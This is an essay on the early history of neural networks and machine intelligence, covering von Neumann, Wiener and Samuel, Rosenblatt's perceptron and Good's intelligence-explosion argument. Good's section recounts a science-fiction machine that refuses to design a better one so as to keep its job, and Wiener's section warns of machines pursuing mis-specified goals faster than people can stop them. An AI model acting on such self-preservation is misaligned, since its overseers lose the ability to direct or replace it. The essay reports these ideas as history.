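Ashby listed other ways to shorten the search. It can take place in a model, as when two astronomers found the position of Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months instead of sweeping the sky with a telescope for years. Knowledge of similar problems can rule out unpromising regions. And if small changes in a setting cause only small changes in the result, the machine can move towards the best value without trying all of them. Turing's all-or-nothing switches had lacked this property. Ashby noted that chess lacks it too, since moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position. He therefore thought chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

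Ashby's conclusion was much more cautious than his opening, where he had said that building could start today. He claimed only that the huge number of combinations was not enough to discredit the method, and that it might still work. Even so, nine years before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, he had argued that people could build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He did not suggest that such a machine would design a better one. His argument did not require artificial neurons, since it applies to any device that can vary its settings and detect whether the result is acceptable.

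### Von Neumann's comparison of brain and computer

Von Neumann was well placed to compare the brain with the computer because he had described the computer's standard design in terms of neurons. Yale University invited him early in 1955 to lecture on the subject the following spring, his widow Klara recalled in a preface reprinted in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. He fell ill before he could give the lectures and died in February 1957. Yale published the unfinished manuscript as *The Computer and the Brain* in 1958. The book is 82 pages long, according to History of Information, with one part on the computer and one on the brain.

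Von Neumann put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about 10^10, or ten billion, which is twice the figure that Good gave for the cortex alone. He then compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his time. His figures were orders of magnitude:

| Measure | Brain | Computer | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for each component | About 100 | 10^6 to 10^7 | Computer, by 10^4 to 10^5 |
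| Relative volume and energy use of each component | 1 | 10^8 to 10^9 | Brain, by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Precision of numbers | 2 or 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits | Computer |
| Memory | Up to 2.8 × 10^20 bits | 10^5 to 10^6 bits | Brain, by at least 10^14 |

The first two rows together mean that a given volume of brain can perform about ten thousand times as many operations per second as the same volume of computer, because it has so many more components, even though each is slow. Von Neumann inferred that an efficient brain would do many things in parallel, while an efficient computer would have fewer and faster components and do more things one after another.

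He also warned that parallel and serial operation are not always interchangeable. Some calculations must be done in order because each step needs the result of the one before. A serial machine doing a parallel task also needs more memory, because it has to store intermediate results that a parallel machine would not.

The estimate of the brain's memory is the least reliable figure in the table. Von Neumann assumed that a nerve cell can receive about 14 distinct impressions a second, that all ten billion cells do so throughout a life of 60 years (about 2 × 10^9 seconds), and that the brain never truly forgets anything. This gives

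14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

The result is at best an upper limit, because von Neumann counted every impression as new information and assumed that the brain keeps all of it. He acknowledged that nobody knew where memory is in the brain or what physical form it takes.

The difference in precision led von Neumann to suggest that the brain's reliability comes from the way nerves transmit numbers. A computer needs ten or more digits because small errors accumulate over the thousands of steps in a long calculation. The brain has only two or three digits of precision, too few for such a calculation, yet it works reliably. In the computer's notation every digit has a definite place, so a single wrong digit can ruin the result. A nerve conveys the strength of a stimulus by how frequently it fires, so a few missing or extra pulses do little harm. He described this as a notation in which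 the statistical properties of a message carry its meaning, in a passage included in organism.earth's collection of quotations from the book.

In the last section of *The Computer and the Brain*, "The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics", von Neumann distinguished two kinds of communication in the nervous system, logical orders and numbers. He argued that the brain must use fewer steps than a computer, and that its logic and mathematics must therefore be structured differently from the ones people write down. He suggested that ordinary mathematics might be a secondary language, built on the one the nervous system uses.

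This suggestion gives some reason to doubt that programming a computer with formal logic can reproduce human thought. But it concerns how the brain works, and a machine might reach the same results in another way. Von Neumann also did not predict that anyone would build a network of ten billion artificial neurons, or that such a network would surpass people. If anything, his comparison of sizes was a reason to think that machines of the brain's complexity were a long way off.

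Some later writers have nevertheless counted von Neumann among the first to predict superhuman machines, because of a remark that his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, reported in a 1958 memorial article. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. This progress seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam's account refers to technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines or neural networks.

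### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener was more worried about machines than Ashby or von Neumann. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and thought this belief gave people false confidence that they could always control machines.

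Wiener's main evidence was a program for playing checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also keeps a record of its games. From time to time it stops playing to work out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, then continues with those. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he reported, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them, though they were still clumsy at finishing off a won game. Chess programs played only as well as a fair amateur. Some of his friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own prediction.

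Wiener thought people could probably work out eventually why a machine had acted as it did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. They may therefore find out too late that they should have switched it off, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before braking. Speed alone can make a machine dangerous, even if it is no more intelligent than its users.

The danger is greater if people have specified the wrong goal. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production months earlier. A machine trained on war games might similarly win on points with a policy that destroyed the country it was supposed to defend. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose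 which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the core of his argument. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

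Samuel was right that his program had no goals of its own. It adjusted its weights because he had programmed it to, by a method he had specified. But Wiener's argument does not require a machine to have a will, since the bottle factory causes harm by doing what its owner programmed it to do. Writing the rules for learning also does not enable a programmer to foresee what a machine will learn, and Samuel could not have played as well as his own program. His claim that nothing new comes out resembles the objection that Ashby had answered in 1956. Ashby could have answered Samuel's final dilemma by accepting that people are mechanical, since he regarded brains and machines as subject to the same laws.

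Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting in 1981 on one of Wiener's earlier articles, he described Wiener's later attitude as an almost paranoid obsession and his fears as largely unjustified. He contrasted this attitude with Wiener's confidence in 1952 that computers were far too large and simple compared with the brain to be a threat in their own right. By 1981, according to Samuel, computer components were a million times faster than those of the brain and were becoming a million times smaller. He accepted that these developments would have alarmed Wiener but still thought that the danger came from human failings.

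Wiener's earlier and later views differed less sharply than Samuel suggested. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, Wiener had already written that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newspaper did not print the draft, but Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes from it.

Wiener's warning applies to any learning machine. The checkers program was not a neural network, although it learned by adjusting numerical weights. Wiener saw no definite limit to machines' progress, and he feared that the rule of machines foreseen in Butler's *Erewhon* was coming nearer. But he expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was superior. He attributed this to the brain's ability to reorganise itself into what is in effect a new machine.

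### Lem's case for growing machines

Wiener saw the gap between what machines do and what people understand mainly as a danger. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem also saw it as a way forward in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the distant future of technology. Lem took up Ashby's idea of an intelligence amplifier and argued that people need not understand such a device to make or use one, since everyone already uses a brain without knowing how it works. Evolution produced the brain without a designer who understood it, and Lem proposed that engineers could imitate evolution and grow systems they could not have designed, including systems that would produce scientific knowledge. He also recognized that if a society handed its government to a machine whose workings were unknown, its members might be unable to tell where the machine's decisions were leading them.

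## Rosenblatt's perceptron and the claims made for it, 1957 to 1962

Ashby's homeostat changed its connections at random until it became stable, and it made no use of settings that had nearly worked. Rosenblatt, who worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted a network that would retain something from every input. He described his first perceptron in 1957, and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research began funding the work that July.

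Rosenblatt (1958) began *The Perceptron* by contrasting two theories of how a brain remembers what it has seen. In the first, the brain stores coded images and compares each new sight with them. In the second, it may store no images. Experience opens new pathways between cells, and a familiar sight triggers the right response through them. Rosenblatt preferred the second theory and called it "connectionist", a word later commonly used for research on neural networks.

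Rosenblatt thought earlier work had left a gap. McCulloch and Pitts could prove what a network would do, but their method needed an exact wiring diagram, which nobody had for the brain. Hebb's theory was closer to biology, but nobody could use it to calculate an animal's behaviour. Rosenblatt assumed that the most important networks are largely random at birth, and he used probability theory to work out how a randomly connected network would behave.

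### Sensory, association and response units

The simplest perceptron has sensory units, association units and response units. The sensory units form an artificial retina, a grid of points that are each on or off depending on the light. Each association unit receives signals from sensory points scattered at random over the retina. Some signals excite it and others inhibit it, and it fires if the excitatory signals outnumber the inhibitory ones by at least its threshold. With a threshold of 2, for instance, it fires when light falls on four of its excitatory points and one of its inhibitory points, because the difference is 3. The response units give the machine's answer, such as "square" or "circle".

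In the first version Rosenblatt analysed, each response has its own set of association units. The response whose set sends the stronger signal wins and then suppresses the association units that do not feed it. Learning changes what Rosenblatt called the value of an association unit, the strength of the signal it sends when it fires, but leaves the wiring unchanged. He called this change reinforcement, whether or not it rewarded a correct answer.

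A small example, with invented numbers, shows how such a machine can recognise a figure it has never seen. Suppose that any figure activates ten association units in each set, and that every unit starts with a value of 1. The experimenter shows a square and forces the response "square", which raises the value of the ten active units in the "square" set to 2. Showing a circle and forcing the response "circle" does the same for ten units in the "circle" set. The experimenter then shows a new square. It covers much of the same area as the old one, so five of the ten units it activates in the "square" set have a value of 2, and that set sends a signal of 15. It has less in common with the circle, so only two of the ten units it activates in the "circle" set have a value of 2, and that set sends a signal of 12. The machine answers "square" because the signal from that set is stronger.

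This requires that an association unit that responds to one square be more likely than average to respond to another square, and less likely than average to respond to a circle. Rosenblatt argued that a suitable perceptron could meet this condition for most simple geometrical forms. The condition fails for random scatterings of dots with arbitrary labels. A perceptron can memorise some of these, but it loses them as their number grows, and it does no better than chance at labelling new ones.

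In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, a popular article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify a shape it had already seen with a probability of 0.92 and a new one with a probability of 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities would approach 0.887, so having seen a shape before would eventually make no difference. Adding association units would bring this limit closer to 1.

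Rosenblatt also wanted to explain Lashley's finding that damage to an animal's brain weakens its memory generally and does not remove particular memories. A perceptron has this property because its memory is distributed, with each thing it has learned spread over many association units and each unit serving many of those things. Removing some units would make it slightly worse at everything.

### From forced learning to error correction

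In most of the experiments Rosenblatt analysed in 1958, the experimenter forced the correct response during training, and the active units gained value whether or not the machine would have answered correctly by itself. He compared several rules for this gain. In the alpha system, each active unit gains a fixed amount and keeps it. In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones in the same set, so the set's total value stays constant. If 20 of 100 units are active and each gains 1, the other 80 each lose 0.25. This stops a response from growing stronger merely because the experimenter has shown more examples of it.

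The operation OR illustrates the danger. Suppose one association unit is active when the first input is 1, another when the second input is 1, and a third all the time. The response is 1 if the values of the active units add up to more than 0, and 0 otherwise. All three values start at 0. Under a simple forced rule, the active units gain 1 when the correct response is 1 and lose 1 when it is 0. After one pass through the four possible examples, all three values are 2. The machine now responds 1 even when both inputs are 0, because the third unit alone contributes 2. More passes make this worse, because the correct response is 1 for three of the four examples. If the experimenter shows the example with both inputs 0 three times in each pass, the values after one pass are 2, 2 and 0, and every response is correct.

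Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, accordingly told users of the alpha system to show each class equally often in forced learning. They also described another method, error correction. The machine gives its own answer, and the trainer changes the values only if the answer is wrong. Rosenblatt had already considered punishing wrong answers in 1958, but together with rewards for right ones. In modern notation, the error-correction rule is

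new value = old value + (t − y) · a

where t is the correct response, y is the machine's response, and a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If the answer is right, t − y is 0 and nothing changes. Applied to OR with the four examples in their natural order, the rule works as follows:

| Step | Inputs | Correct response | Sum | Machine's response | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
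| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 8 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 9 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 |

With values of 1, 1 and 0, the four sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so every answer is right and the values stop changing. The machine has learned OR after four corrections, although the examples were as unbalanced as before.

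### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt (1962) proved in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that if some set of values would make the perceptron classify every stimulus correctly, error correction will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting values and any order of the stimuli, as long as each stimulus keeps coming back.

The mathematician Albert Novikoff published a shorter proof, also in 1962, that limits the number of corrections. In this proof, each stimulus is a list x, with a 1 for each active association unit and a 0 for each inactive one, and the signs are reversed if the correct response is 0. The machine's values form a list w, and the machine is certain to respond correctly to a stimulus when the product w · x (the sum of the products of matching entries) is positive. Let w* be a solution scaled to length 1, let γ be the smallest value of w*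 · x across all stimuli, and let R be the length of the longest x.

Each correction adds the misclassified x to w. If w starts at zero, then after k corrections w · w* is at least kγ, because every correction has added at least γ. The length of w grows more slowly. A correction takes place only when w · x is zero or negative, so it adds at most R² to the squared length of w, which is therefore at most kR² after k corrections. But w · w* cannot be greater than the length of w, so

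kγ ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ R²/γ²

For OR, R² is 3 and the best solution has γ = 1/3, so there can be at most 27 corrections. There were four.

The condition that a solution must exist is a serious limitation, because training changes only the values and leaves the random connections between the retina and the association units as they are. If those units do not respond in a way that allows a solution, as with exclusive-or and the three units above, the corrections never end. Rosenblatt also proved that some perceptrons have a solution for every possible classification. The simplest such design has a separate association unit for each possible pattern, so a retina of 400 points would require 2^400 units, or about 10^120. The convergence theorem also applies only to stimuli used in training. It does not guarantee correct responses to new stimuli, although classifying these was the reason for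 building a perceptron.

### The demonstration of July 1958

Rosenblatt had not yet built a perceptron when he presented the idea at a press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958, so he simulated one on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer.

In the experiment, the 704 received cards with squares marked on either the left or the right side. For the first fifty trials it did not distinguish between them. Then it began to register "Q" for the left squares and "O" for the right ones, according to the *New York Times* report, part of which Visionary Marketing reproduces. Rosenblatt told the reporters that he could explain the learning only in highly technical terms, but that the computer had undergone a "self-induced change in the wiring diagram".

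Distinguishing left from right is about the easiest task for a perceptron, because the two kinds of card light up different parts of the retina. A single light-sensitive cell on one side could do it. The demonstration showed that the distinction could emerge from changes in the association units, without a programmer's rule, but it did not show that the machine could recognise a shape wherever it appeared, which Rosenblatt regarded as the main difficulty.

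Rosenblatt had run other simulations on the 704, and reported in 1958 that they confirmed all the main predictions of his theory. But he left the details for later publications, and the figures he published that year for squares and circles came from calculations rather than simulations. Good was interested in the perceptron from the start, but in December 1958 he knew only of "a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles.

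### The Mark I

The Mark I Perceptron, which the Navy had paid for, was working by February 1960, the date of its manual. A camera projected an image onto 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. The machine had eight response units and, judging from the wiring panel that Hay and colleagues describe, 512 association units in 64 groups of eight. Each association unit used a small electric motor to keep its value. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator turned a switch and waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, then turned it again and waited about as long.

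The operator could hold a pattern in front of the camera under floodlights or enter it on a panel of switches. A bank of neon lamps showed which sensors were active. In forced learning, the operator used switches to set the response units to the correct answer. In error correction, the operator set the reinforcement to negative to weaken the machine's wrong response.

*The machine that learned too early* (2026) reports that the Mark I told squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy and squares from diamonds with 100 per cent. It also learned to tell the letter X from the letter E without error after 20 training examples. Some of these results may come from simulations on the 704 rather than the Mark I. The results are good, but the tasks had only two possible answers and used clean, isolated figures, so they are no evidence about faces, speech or crowded scenes.

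The manual also qualifies the claim that a perceptron needed no teacher. Without one, the Mark I could divide patterns into classes of its own, but it might do so by shape, size, position or frequency of occurrence. An operator who wanted it to separate squares from circles, rather than large figures from small ones, generally had to train it.

### What the Navy, the press and Rosenblatt promised

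The best-known claim about the perceptron opens the *New York Times* report of 8 July 1958. The report said the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected would be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later writers have often attributed this expectation to Rosenblatt rather than to the Navy. The report did attribute several other bold statements to him, and some of these also appear in the popular article he wrote that summer.

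| Claim | Who made it, according to the *Times* | Rosenblatt's popular article |
|---|---|---|
| It would recognise its surroundings without human training | The Navy | The same claim in almost the same words |
| It would think like the human brain | Rosenblatt, who said it would be the first device to do so | The subtitle compares it to the human mind |
| It would walk | The Navy | Absent |
| It would translate speech | Nobody named ("it was predicted") | Possible one stage beyond what then seemed attainable |
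| It would explore other planets | Rosenblatt, as a possibility | A "robot passenger" might describe new environments |
| It would reproduce itself and be conscious | The Navy expected it; Rosenblatt called it possible in principle | Absent |

The row on consciousness suggests how the famous opening sentence may have come about. Rosenblatt said that brains could in principle be built that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. This philosophical claim did not commit him to anything about the machine then under construction. In the opening sentence, it became something the Navy expected of its computer. Either the Navy's spokesmen or the reporter may have made this change.

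A second report in the *Times*, on 13 July, had the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". In it, Navy officers hesitated to call the device a machine because it was so much like a "human being without life".

Some of the exaggeration came from Rosenblatt himself. His article begins with science fiction about machines with human qualities and announces that people are "about to witness the birth of such a machine". He wrote that it would be capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control", a description the Navy used almost word for word. He supported the claim with a theorem that a perceptron whose values gradually decay could be expected to divide the stimuli of "any arbitrary environment" into meaningful classes without help. Later in the article, he proposed that perceptrons might prepare abstracts of scientific papers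 and, in the more distant future, land aircraft.

The article also contains cautions that the newspapers left out. Rosenblatt thought that a perceptron used for translation might need an ordinary digital computer to help with grammar and syntax. He said that nobody could yet evaluate such speculations, and that the cost of an association unit would have to fall to a few percent of what it was then. He expected no practical applications in the immediate future and did not know whether the next stage would take two years or ten.

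His technical paper is more sober still. Rosenblatt asked whether the perceptron could perform the functions involved in human speech and thinking, and found that it seemed to reach its limit at relationships. It could learn to name the colour of an object if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right, but it generally could not learn to obey "Name the object left of the square". Rosenblatt compared this limitation to that of certain patients with brain damage, and concluded that some system "more advanced in principle" seemed to be necessary. The journal received the paper on 23 April 1958, more than two months before the press conference, so Rosenblatt knew of a basic limitation when he spoke to the reporters. His popular article does not mention it.

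### The dispute at the National Physical Laboratory

In November 1958 Rosenblatt took the perceptron to a four-day symposium in London on the "mechanisation of thought processes", held at the laboratory that had dismissed Turing's report ten years earlier. TIME's *Machines with Experience* described the meeting's purpose as finding ways to raise computers above the rank of "half-witted prodigies". The programme included both approaches to machine intelligence. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the proceedings lists papers on the nervous system by Ashby and the British researcher Albert Uttley, and papers on programming by the Americans Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy.

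Rosenblatt told this audience that only one machine before the perceptron, Ashby's homeostat, had proved capable of spontaneous improvement, as opposed to learning under a teacher. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer answered that the paper showed "tendencies to exaggerated claims" and that this one was untrue. He added that perhaps Rosenblatt had rightly assumed that everyone present had heard of Uttley's work. Uttley was on the same programme and had been writing about networks that learn from probabilities since 1954, three years before the first perceptron.

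Beer was right that Rosenblatt had neglected a predecessor. It is less clear whether Uttley's machines refute Rosenblatt's exact claim. One of them consisted of nine light-sensitive cells connected through leaky condensers, and according to Good, Uttley trained it to recognise T-shaped shadows. That is learning under a teacher, which Rosenblatt had excluded. But the homeostat was a poor example of improvement, since it got no better with practice.

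In the technical paper he submitted in April, before the London symposium, Rosenblatt credited Uttley as one of those who had elaborated the position on which perceptron theory rested. Copeland and Proudfoot call this acknowledgement generous but place it after the symposium. Because Rosenblatt gave the credit without prompting from Beer, his failure to mention Uttley in London is harder to explain, but it is also unlikely that he was trying to hide a debt.

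Rosenblatt had other predecessors besides Uttley. W. K. Taylor, also in Britain, had published a similar model in 1956. Rosenblatt agreed that Taylor's artificial neurons were very much like his own, but saw one important difference. Learning changed the threshold in Taylor's neurons and the strength of the output in Rosenblatt's. Farley and Clark, who had simulated a small network at MIT in 1954, came closer still to the perceptron. Their units had thresholds and adjustable connections, and their training method was similar to the ones Rosenblatt later studied. In 1962 he called their mechanism for generalising from one pattern to another "essentially identical to that found in simple perceptrons".

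Rosenblatt's own contributions were still substantial. He produced a mathematical theory of a whole class of networks, a large machine to test it on, and the convergence theorem, a lasting result about machines that a teacher corrects. But the theory was in poor shape in November 1958. Two people told Good that Rosenblatt had said at the symposium that his new mathematical work replaced the old and was itself incorrect. If so, within a few months he had withdrawn the basis for his claim that summer about learning without a teacher.

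### The perceptron as a model of the brain

In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, which he finished in March 1961, Rosenblatt tried to correct the impression the perceptron had made in 1958. He gave three reasons for scientists' hostility to it. His early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. The popular press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and an Oklahoma newspaper had announced a "Frankenstein Monster". Most important, he thought, people had misunderstood the programme's purpose. He wrote that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that he was not primarily concerned with inventing devices for artificial intelligence, though inventors were welcome to use his results.

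This fits Rosenblatt's technical paper of 1958, which he published in a psychological journal and presented as a theory of learning. It fits his popular article less well, because there he promised a machine, named its possible uses and compared it favourably with everything engineers had designed before. In the preface he mentions the newspapers' part in the affair but not his own.

Rosenblatt is also more open in the book about what simple perceptrons lacked. He gave a chapter to the capabilities and deficiencies of the three-layer machines, and much of the rest of the book to larger designs with additional layers or with connections running sideways and backwards. One chapter covers machines in which the connections from the retina also learn, and includes a procedure for passing corrections back to those connections. The recognition of abstract relations, which the perceptron could not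 do in 1958, appears in the part of the book that includes problems for future study.

Rosenblatt believed that neural networks could be intelligent, which is the first of the three claims that make up the expectation of neural ultraintelligent machines. He hoped to find laws of organisation common to "machines and men". But he did not predict in any of these writings that a machine would surpass people, and the press reports of July 1958 do not attribute such a prediction to him either. The boldest statements were that a machine would think as the brain does, or be conscious as people are. In *Perceptron* (2025), a book composed partly of collages from press texts, Dobson and Mosteirin have him name love, hope and despair as things beyond the machine's power. Rosenblatt also gave no argument that a perceptron could design a better perceptron, the step on which Good's intelligence explosion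 depends.

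## Good's argument that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a neural network

Good argued that a machine containing a large neural network would probably surpass people, a claim Rosenblatt never made even as a possibility for the perceptron. He developed the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, an essay of 1962, and his 1965 paper on the first ultraintelligent machine. He knew early computers well. During the war he had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, partly as the main statistician in a team led by Turing, according to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996).

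### The IBM lecture of 1958

Good was interested in perceptrons but unenthusiastic about Rosenblatt's results. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn his theorems, so Good wanted to judge the machine by its experiments, but he could find no proper report of them. He credited Rosenblatt first with coining a good name and with a lot of publicity that had helped bring in a $100,000 grant. He also credited him with trying to prove theorems about large groups of artificial neurons. Good thought mathematicians should take up this work, because without theory the number of simulations needed could be very large.

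Good favored random networks because he thought a large enough one would contain every network that anyone will ever need. Connecting every unit to every other would achieve the same thing, but a random network has more variety for the same amount spent on connections. He also argued that a designer who plans everything may exclude something useful. "Planning removes freedom," he wrote. His argument gives a reason to expect that a random network contains the right circuit, but it doesn't help anyone find that circuit, which was also the difficulty with Turing's B-type machines.

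Good called the question of how closely a designer should imitate the brain "the 64-million dollar question" and listed fifteen features that might matter. They included the vast number of neurons, their parallel operation, the ability to feel pain, the effects of drugs and the fact that people can become mentally ill. He speculated about several of these without settling which ones a machine would need. He saw the number of neurons as a reason for doubt, especially as a chimpanzee has almost as many as a person. But he expected electronic units to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and thought that engineers could work more intelligently than evolution, which he called "extremely wasteful and blind".

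Good guessed that efficient machines would ultimately combine a general-purpose computer with networks that were at least partly random. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest. For example, a program might check a proof, while a network might recognise a face. Good compared this division to the one between the conscious and unconscious minds.

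Good wrote that once people had a capable enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he said. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

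Good also supported work on symbolic programs, which he considered especially important because it would give people a chance to adapt to very good machines. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Symbolic programs on general-purpose computers were already having some limited success, and he expected work on them to lengthen this transition.

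Suppose, for instance, that a brain-like machine would reach the critical size in 20 years and that the explosion would follow a year later. People who had seen nothing useful until then would have one year to adapt. If ordinary programs became useful after five years, people would have 16 years. But this assumes that the programs would not bring the explosion closer, and Good did not discuss the possibility that they would. If they helped engineers design the brain-like machine, and the explosion came after eight years instead of 21, people would have only three years of experience with useful machines.

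### From lizard to Newton

By 1962 Good had begun to doubt that programming would be enough. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he was still impressed by what programs could do. One had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by observing that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image, a proof that its programmers would not have thought of. An important test for the future was whether people could program a computer in ordinary typed language. He thought they could only if nearly perfect machine translation was possible, and that such translation would require a deep analysis of meaning.

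If programming techniques could not achieve this, machines might need something of the brain's structure, including random-looking networks. Some programs already used reinforcement, the strengthening or weakening of behaviour by reward or punishment. Good thought reinforcement might be much more effective in a structure where many parts worked at once. People would train such a machine like a baby, with demonstrations and reinforcement at first and with talk later.

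Good concluded that the main problem was perhaps to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, "totally unable to play draughts", because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton "and better" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

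The comparison with a lizard is a useful corrective to the checkers programs, which could play a game no lizard can play but lacked most of a lizard's abilities. But the number of years is a poor measure of difficulty, because much of that evolution concerned matters such as digestion and reproduction, and it was not directed at producing intelligence. In 1965 Good kept the idea but moved the hard part from the lizard to the ape. He thought a baby's ability to become familiar with the world was more remarkable than anything it learned later, so he expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

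The step from an ordinary baby to Newton matters more for Good's forecast because it connects neural networks with machines that surpass people. Newton's brain was built on the same plan as everyone else's, which suggests that a network with ordinary human intelligence could be made somewhat more intelligent without any new principle. Good considered the objection that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can, and that this could explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head might make a person top-heavy, which would not limit a machine. His reply removes one reason to expect machines to stop at the human level, but Newton's example gives no evidence about minds far more intelligent than his.

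Good also admitted that machines might have such a ceiling. They would then be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, but gifted people would find most of the results uninspired. In that case, the main hope for an explosive development in science would be specially bred men and women. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

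In a note to the essay, Good thought people would tend to say that a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. Reinforcement was liable to produce such decisions. He had in mind suitable programs as well as brain-like machines, but this definition fits a large network especially well because the reasons for its decision may be spread over thousands of connections. The programmer of a checkers program with a few weights, by contrast, can look up why it preferred a move.

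The same note describes how a machine might reinforce itself without a teacher. Suppose it sorts animals into groups by shape, then finds that the animals in each group also eat similar food. It did not use food to form the groups, so the agreement is a sign that they are useful. The machine should therefore strengthen the procedure that produced them and start to give food a small weight too. This proposal was more definite than Rosenblatt's promise that a perceptron would divide any environment into meaningful classes by itself.

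### The explosion in the 1965 paper

Good based the 1965 paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He opened it with the statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He argued in two sentences that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at designing machines too, so it could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

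Good's first conclusion, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, follows from his definition, provided that better machines are possible. An intelligence explosion also requires that the improvements do not run out or shrink too quickly. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, by some suitable measure, progress has no limit. But if the second improvement is only 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on, no later machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The speed of progress also depends on how long each machine takes to design and build. Good's word "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, though a machine that far surpassed every human engineer could well keep finding improvements for a long time.

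Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no calculation for this, and it presumably rests on the same reasoning as the small step to Newton. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden overlooked this possibility when he said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical.

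Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

So far, nothing in the argument depends on neurons. Good's case for a network starts from the size and speed of the brain.

### Why the machine would have to work in parallel

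Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which would make them roughly a million times as fast as neurons. But the cortex's five billion neurons can all work at the same time. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once.

Good did not set out the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. At one addition per pulse, such a computer would take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to do the five trillion additions in a single moment of the cortex's activity. If that moment lasts a thousandth of a second, the computer is five million times too slow and would take almost two months to simulate one second of thought. About five million such computers would have to work together to match the brain's speed.

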